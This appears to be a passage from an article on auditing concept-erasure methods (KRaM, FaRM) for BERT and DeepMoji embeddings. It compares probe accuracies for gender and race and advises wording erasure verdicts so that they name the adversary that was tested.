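The attacker is the most likely reason for the different results on KRaM, but the two teams also trained KRaM separately, and one version may have erased less than the other. Saillenfest and Lemberger's version seems faithful to the original, since an attacker on tweets predicted race with 53.7% accuracy after their KRaM and 54.0% after the original. But the two versions might still differ on biographies. Either team could settle this quickly by running its attackers on the other's erased vectors.

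FaRM poses the same problem. Its developers reported 55.6% accuracy for gender on the biographies, while Saillenfest and Lemberger got 58.8% with their version. Profession accuracy was almost identical, at 55.8% and 55.6%. The 3-point difference in gender accuracy could come from how the eraser was trained or how the attacker was trained.

The papers disagree about which encoder produced some of the vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that they encoded the tweets with BERT, but Saillenfest and Lemberger, who reused those vectors, write that they came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The vectors have 300 dimensions, which matches DeepMoji and not the usual BERT model, which has 768. Anyone who compared these results with others for BERT on tweets might mistake a difference between encoders for a difference between erasers.

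### How to word a verdict

Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if authors put the adversary in the verdict itself. Here is a bad verdict on the biographies:

> KRaM successfully removes gender from BERT embeddings.

A reader cannot tell who failed to find gender, how hard they tried or what would have counted as success. The sentence also seems to cover every use of BERT. A better version, using Saillenfest and Lemberger's figures, would be:

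> We applied KRaM to frozen BERT vectors of biographies and trained a scikit-learn neural network on the erased vectors of about 260,000 people. The network predicted the gender of new people with 56.4% accuracy, averaged over five runs, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender and 99.4% before erasure. For this attacker, the result is within our limit of 5 points above guessing. We did not test SVMs, attackers who know a person's profession, or anyone who can fine-tune BERT.

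The 5-point limit is invented for the example, and in a real audit, auditors should set the limit before seeing the results. If a later team reached 62% with an SVM, their result would not contradict a verdict worded this way, because the first team had listed that test as missing. The new result would tell anyone who expects an attacker to use an SVM that the vectors fail the same limit.
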